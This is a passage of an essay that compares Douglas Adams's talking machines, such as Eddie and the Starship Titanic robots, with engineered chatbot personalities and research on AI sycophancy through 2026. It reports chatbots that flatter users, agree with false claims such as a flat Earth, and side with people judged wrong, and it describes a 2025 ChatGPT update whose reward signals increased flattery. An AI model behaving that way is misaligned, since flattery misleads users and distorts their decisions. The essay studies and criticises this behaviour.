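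The player makes Marsinta agreeable because an agreeable receptionist is convenient, which resembles what the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation did to its doors. The player has at least met Marsinta before changing her and knows what she was like.

The moods also used up a lot of dialogue. Richards told Popular Science that each robot had five levels of response, so a game with about seven robots really had thirty-five. If the 10,000 lines were divided evenly, each version would have fewer than 300, or less than half an hour of the 16 hours of speech. The robots therefore had to stop cooperating fairly soon, at what Richards called their "Fuck Off Point". After a handful of exchanges, Fentible announces a memory failure and remains morose and nearly useless until the player resets him.

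### Recording the players

On 23 January 1998, about three months before the release, Adams told the journalist Andrew Brown how the team worked out what the robots should say. Brown typed notes as they talked and later published them as *the voice of Douglas Adams*. The team began with a rudimentary script based on guesses about what people might type, but the script missed 99 reactions out of 100. They then recorded people playing, rewrote the script and started again.

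Yoz Grahame, who worked on the game's websites, confirms this in a comment under Brown's notes. He says there was little substitute for weeks of playtesting, during which the engineer Jason Williams found thousands of things players were really saying and adapted the program to them. Grahame also mentions Williams's work with VelociText, a parser made by the Virtus Corporation. Popular Science says Williams's department built SpookiTalk from scratch, but a February 1998 press release, reproduced in MobyGames' *Starship Titanic*, supports Grahame.

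Adams told Brown that he still sometimes thought "STUPID machine" when the program missed an obvious reply. At other times it seemed spooky, because it combined material from distant parts of the game that the writers had forgotten. He didn't think it understood language. He compared the work to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner gets ever closer to the finish without reaching it. He also compared it to sawing someone in half, which is very difficult as a medical problem but easy if the aim is only to convince an audience.

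Brown then remarked that people really want to be fooled, and that even very stupid bots can seem intelligent if they behave as people expect. Adams replied, "Yes: you just try to get a fucking actor to understand anything." He agreed, but his joke shifted the subject from the audience to the performer. An actor can deliver a speech convincingly without understanding it if someone else has written it well.

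The plot of *Starship Titanic* makes good use of what Brown described. Early on, a robot warns the player that everyone aboard has gone "a little doolally", so when a forgetful doorman misses the point of a question, the player can attribute it to the robot's confusion rather than a fault in the program.

The packaging called SpookiTalk "truly revolutionary" and its effect "uncanny", in language reminiscent of the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation's marketing, but reviewers were harder to convince. The games site IGN gave the game 4.9 out of 10, and CNN wished that the characters would remember previous conversations. Williams told Popular Science that the promotion had invited people to say anything they liked to the robots without preparing them for the technology's limits.

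Emma Westecott, who worked on the gameplay, admitted that "we didn't consider the players at all, really". Although the team spent weeks recording players, it may have studied what they typed without asking whether they were enjoying themselves, much as the Nutri-Matic studied Arthur.

Adams had begun to think about a bigger talking machine before the poor reviews came. He told Salon that he wanted to turn the Guide into a live service that used artificial intelligence to give people personal advice through the web, a handheld computer or the television. He disliked servile and badly designed machines, but he had been writing for machines that talked back, on and off, since 1984. In *Starship Titanic* the player wins by finding the missing parts of Titania and restoring her mind, whereas Zaphod had threatened Eddie's with an axe. Adams appears at the end as the ship's architect to thank the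 player, and says he knows that Titania isn't real, or at least not "really real".

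## Designed personalities and flattery in real chatbots, up to 2026

In *Announcing Grok* (2023), Elon Musk's AI company xAI introduced a chatbot "modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy". Adams had talked twenty-five years earlier of turning the Guide into a live service that used artificial intelligence. xAI promised that Grok would answer almost anything and, "far harder, even suggest what questions to ask". The company also promised a bit of wit and a rebellious streak, and asked people who hate humour not to use it.

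The line about questions is presumably a nod to Deep Thought, the computer in the first novel that spends seven and a half million years working out that the answer to life, the universe and everything is forty-two, then tells its owners that they never knew what the question was. xAI took its inspiration from the handbook rather than the ship, so Grok is meant to be irreverent, not eager like Eddie. Its personality is still engineered, and xAI advertised its wit alongside its access to live posts on X. The handbook was an odd choice for a reference tool, since Adams made it famous for being wrong. xAI concedes in its announcement that Grok "can still generate false or contradictory information".

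In the newsletter essay *Don't Panic, but Douglas Adams Predicted All of This*, krisstgabriel considers the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation the better comparison. krisstgabriel notes that Eddie came roughly nineteen years before Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office 97 that offered people help with their letters. Google's Gemini now pops up on the writer's phone in much the same way. The writer also owns a blender whose voice control is useless while it is running, and which sometimes says "I'm here!" when nobody has spoken to it.

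The blender resembles the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation's products. But Clippy and the blender annoy people by interrupting them, and neither flatters anyone. People open a chatbot on purpose, often to ask for feedback on something they have done, which gives it far more opportunity to flatter them.

### Personality as a setting

In February 2026 Amazon gave its voice assistant Alexa+ three optional personalities, Brief, Chill and Sweet, as Android Authority (2026) reported. It soon added Sassy, which swears (with the swearing censored) and won't work when Amazon's children's mode is on. Amazon says that it builds each style from five dimensions:

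- expressiveness, from concise to verbose
- emotional openness, from reserved to enthusiastic
- formality, from professional to casual
- directness, from diplomatic to blunt
- humour, from subtle wit to overt sarcasm

Sweet, one of the personality styles for Alexa+, closely resembles Eddie. Engadget's *Amazon introduces three personality styles for Alexa+* quotes a sample in which a user asks how it's going and Sweet replies, "I'm radiating pure joy and ready to make your day incredibly amazing!" Eddie wanted to make Zaphod's day nicer and nicer. Amazon calls Sweet's warmth "genuine", the word the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation used in "Genuine People Personalities". Unlike Zaphod with Eddie, customers can turn Sweet off. Another style, Brief, makes no small talk, which is how Zaphod wanted Eddie to behave. Amazon describes it as its answer to people who asked for shorter replies.

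ChatGPT has a longer list of personalities. Besides the default, OpenAI offers Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical, and tells users to pick whichever feels "most useful or enjoyable". Cynical resembles Marvin. In its sample exchange, a user asks for a simple maze game, and the chatbot supplies one and predicts that the player will wonder why they didn't just go outside.

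In December 2025 OpenAI added separate controls for ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. In the examples in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the warmer answer to a request for interview tips begins "You've got this", while the cooler one starts with company research. Adams gave his software agent in *Hyperland* a similar slider in 1990, with one end labelled servile.

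There is a reasonable case for giving chatbots personalities, because people enjoy them. *The dark side of chatbots with 'personality'* (2026), a generally hostile column, admits this and explains that people are built to enjoy conversation, take jokes as a sign of intelligence and like a companion they can control. *Personality and Persuasion*, from Ethan Mollick's AI newsletter One Useful Thing, adds that a good personality makes a model easier to work with.

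A firm character might also make a chatbot less likely to give in to users. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, a paper on the theory of AI flattery, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) observe that a human flatterer's own personality limits what he will say. Language models have less to restrain them. They often disagree with a user at first, then give way when pressed. A designer who wants a chatbot to hold the same opinion when asked repeatedly therefore has a good reason to give it a settled character, provided that agreeing with people isn't part of that character.

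The column's objection is that a company can make money from the extra time people spend with a chatbot they have grown attached to. OpenAI also discovered a technical problem through goblins.

ChatGPT used to have a personality called Nerdy. To train it, OpenAI rewarded the model for replies in a playful, nerdy style, and the reward turned out to favour metaphors with creatures in them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to replies for users who had never chosen Nerdy, probably because some of the model's own replies went back into its training data. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. By then it had begun training the next model, GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins so often that the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to keep them out.

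OpenAI says that a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates. That may well be true of choosing one from the menu, but when the company rewarded one manner of speaking in one setting, it altered the model for everybody. Mentions of goblins made that change easy to measure, while other changes might be harder to detect.

### How approval turned into flattery

A year earlier, the unwanted habit had been flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong.

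It trains a chatbot partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a signal based on their preferences will reward agreement, even with people who are wrong. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to make the chatbot flatter users.

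Mollick gives an example of how people's preferences can mislead. Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in LM Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. When someone asked for a riddle with the answer 3.145, Meta's model praised the challenge and wrote a long, emoji-filled riddle that made no sense. The voter preferred it to a rival's dull but correct riddle.

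The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to new models and report their impressions, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Joanne Jang, then the company's head of model behaviour, said that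 OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

OpenAI collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users, trained the model on them and tested the result on more users, who approved. If Marvin is right about the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation, its marketing division made nearly the opposite mistake by never asking customers for their opinions.

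Users also complained that GPT-5, which OpenAI released later in 2025, felt cold. ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025) reports that the company then made it "warmer and friendlier". A friend can be warm and still tell someone that a business plan is terrible, so these users weren't necessarily asking for flattery. Researchers have tested whether a language model can be both warm and candid.

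### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

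The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth was probably the cause of the problem. The warm models did as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and, with one exception, of broad knowledge, so a company that relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

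Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. That is closer to what a user does with a warmth control, though the researchers did not test ChatGPT's. They also warn that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that people may seldom confide something sad when they ask a factual question.

### Counting the flattery

Most questions people ask chatbots about their own lives have no correct answer to check against, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared chatbots' replies with people's. They gave 11 models thousands of descriptions of things users had done or were considering, and counted how often the replies endorsed those actions. On average, the models endorsed them 49% more often than humans did.

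Two thousand of the descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only cases in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly dubious actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that took their side, and the others got one that didn't. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments,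 where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply.

In one of those, the researchers also varied the tone. Some participants read a warm, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one, but the tone made no significant difference to how far in the right they felt. A chatbot can apparently mislead someone about a quarrel just as well in a neutral tone. This is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmth does harm, because Cheng and colleagues varied the tone and kept the verdict fixed, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to adopt a warmer tone and found that the answers changed with it.

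Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured flattery in 37,657 conversations in which people had asked the company's chatbot, Claude, for advice about their lives. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

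The 9% can't be compared with the 51% from Reddit, because agreeing was the wrong answer in all of the forum cases. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, although a company that wanted a flattering result would be unlikely to have published the 38%. The pattern is plausible in any case, because the chatbot gets only one person's version of a quarrel, and there is very little to check a spiritual belief against.

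By the end of 2026, newer models had replaced all the ones these figures describe, and the rates can change quickly. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that newer versions of Claude halved sycophancy in relationship advice.

### What kind of flatterer Eddie is

Du and colleagues divide AI sycophancy into three types. A chatbot shows informational sycophancy if it agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and cognitive sycophancy if it endorses a poor judgement, such as a student's belief that one failed exam has probably ruined their future. It shows affective sycophancy if it reinforces a mood, for instance by telling a furious user that anyone would be just as angry.

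Eddie, who is honest about the facts and praises nobody's plans, doesn't really fit any of these types of sycophancy. Affective sycophancy is closest because it concerns feelings, but it requires a machine to pick up the user's mood, and Eddie is happy whatever mood the crew are in. An affectively sycophantic Eddie would have told the crew they had every right to be upset about the missiles.

Eddie also gushes unprompted. Du and colleagues note that human flatterers tend to take the initiative, while chatbots mostly wait for the user to express an opinion and then agree with it. So Eddie behaves less like a chatbot than a salesman, which is what Adams compared him to.

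### Why Zaphod hates it and the volunteers didn't

The crew of the Heart of Gold can't stand Eddie. Cheng's participants, however, rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the others, trusted the chatbot that gave them more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. If Adams was predicting how people would respond to an ingratiating machine, these results are strong evidence that he was wrong.

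Length of exposure can't be the whole reason the participants didn't get sick of it. They had only eight rounds of chat, much less contact than people sharing a starship would have, but Zaphod has worked with Eddie only briefly when he first reaches for a pencil.

More importantly, Cheng's chatbot told people they had been right in a quarrel they cared about, while Eddie tells Zaphod how great Eddie feels. Zaphod would much rather hear about himself. The experiment also gives a little support to Zaphod's dislike of Eddie's manner. Taking the user's side raised people's trust in the chatbot's integrity, but less so when the reply was warm and human-sounding.

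The participants may also have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because they disliked being told off by the other one, which disapproved of what they had done. The researchers had no neutral chatbot to compare, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Du and colleagues point out that people usually flatter one another in front of witnesses, who may laugh, whereas a chatbot normally flatters one person in private. Eddie addresses the whole bridge, so everyone there can hear that he is equally thrilled with all of them. In April 2025, the new GPT-4o's flattery became similarly public. Users who tried the model before its release had liked it, but after the release people began posting its replies on social media, and Mollick found that ChatGPT was flattering everyone, not just him. Cheng's participants couldn't compare replies in this way, and none of them heard the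 chatbot tell the other person in the quarrel that he had been right too.
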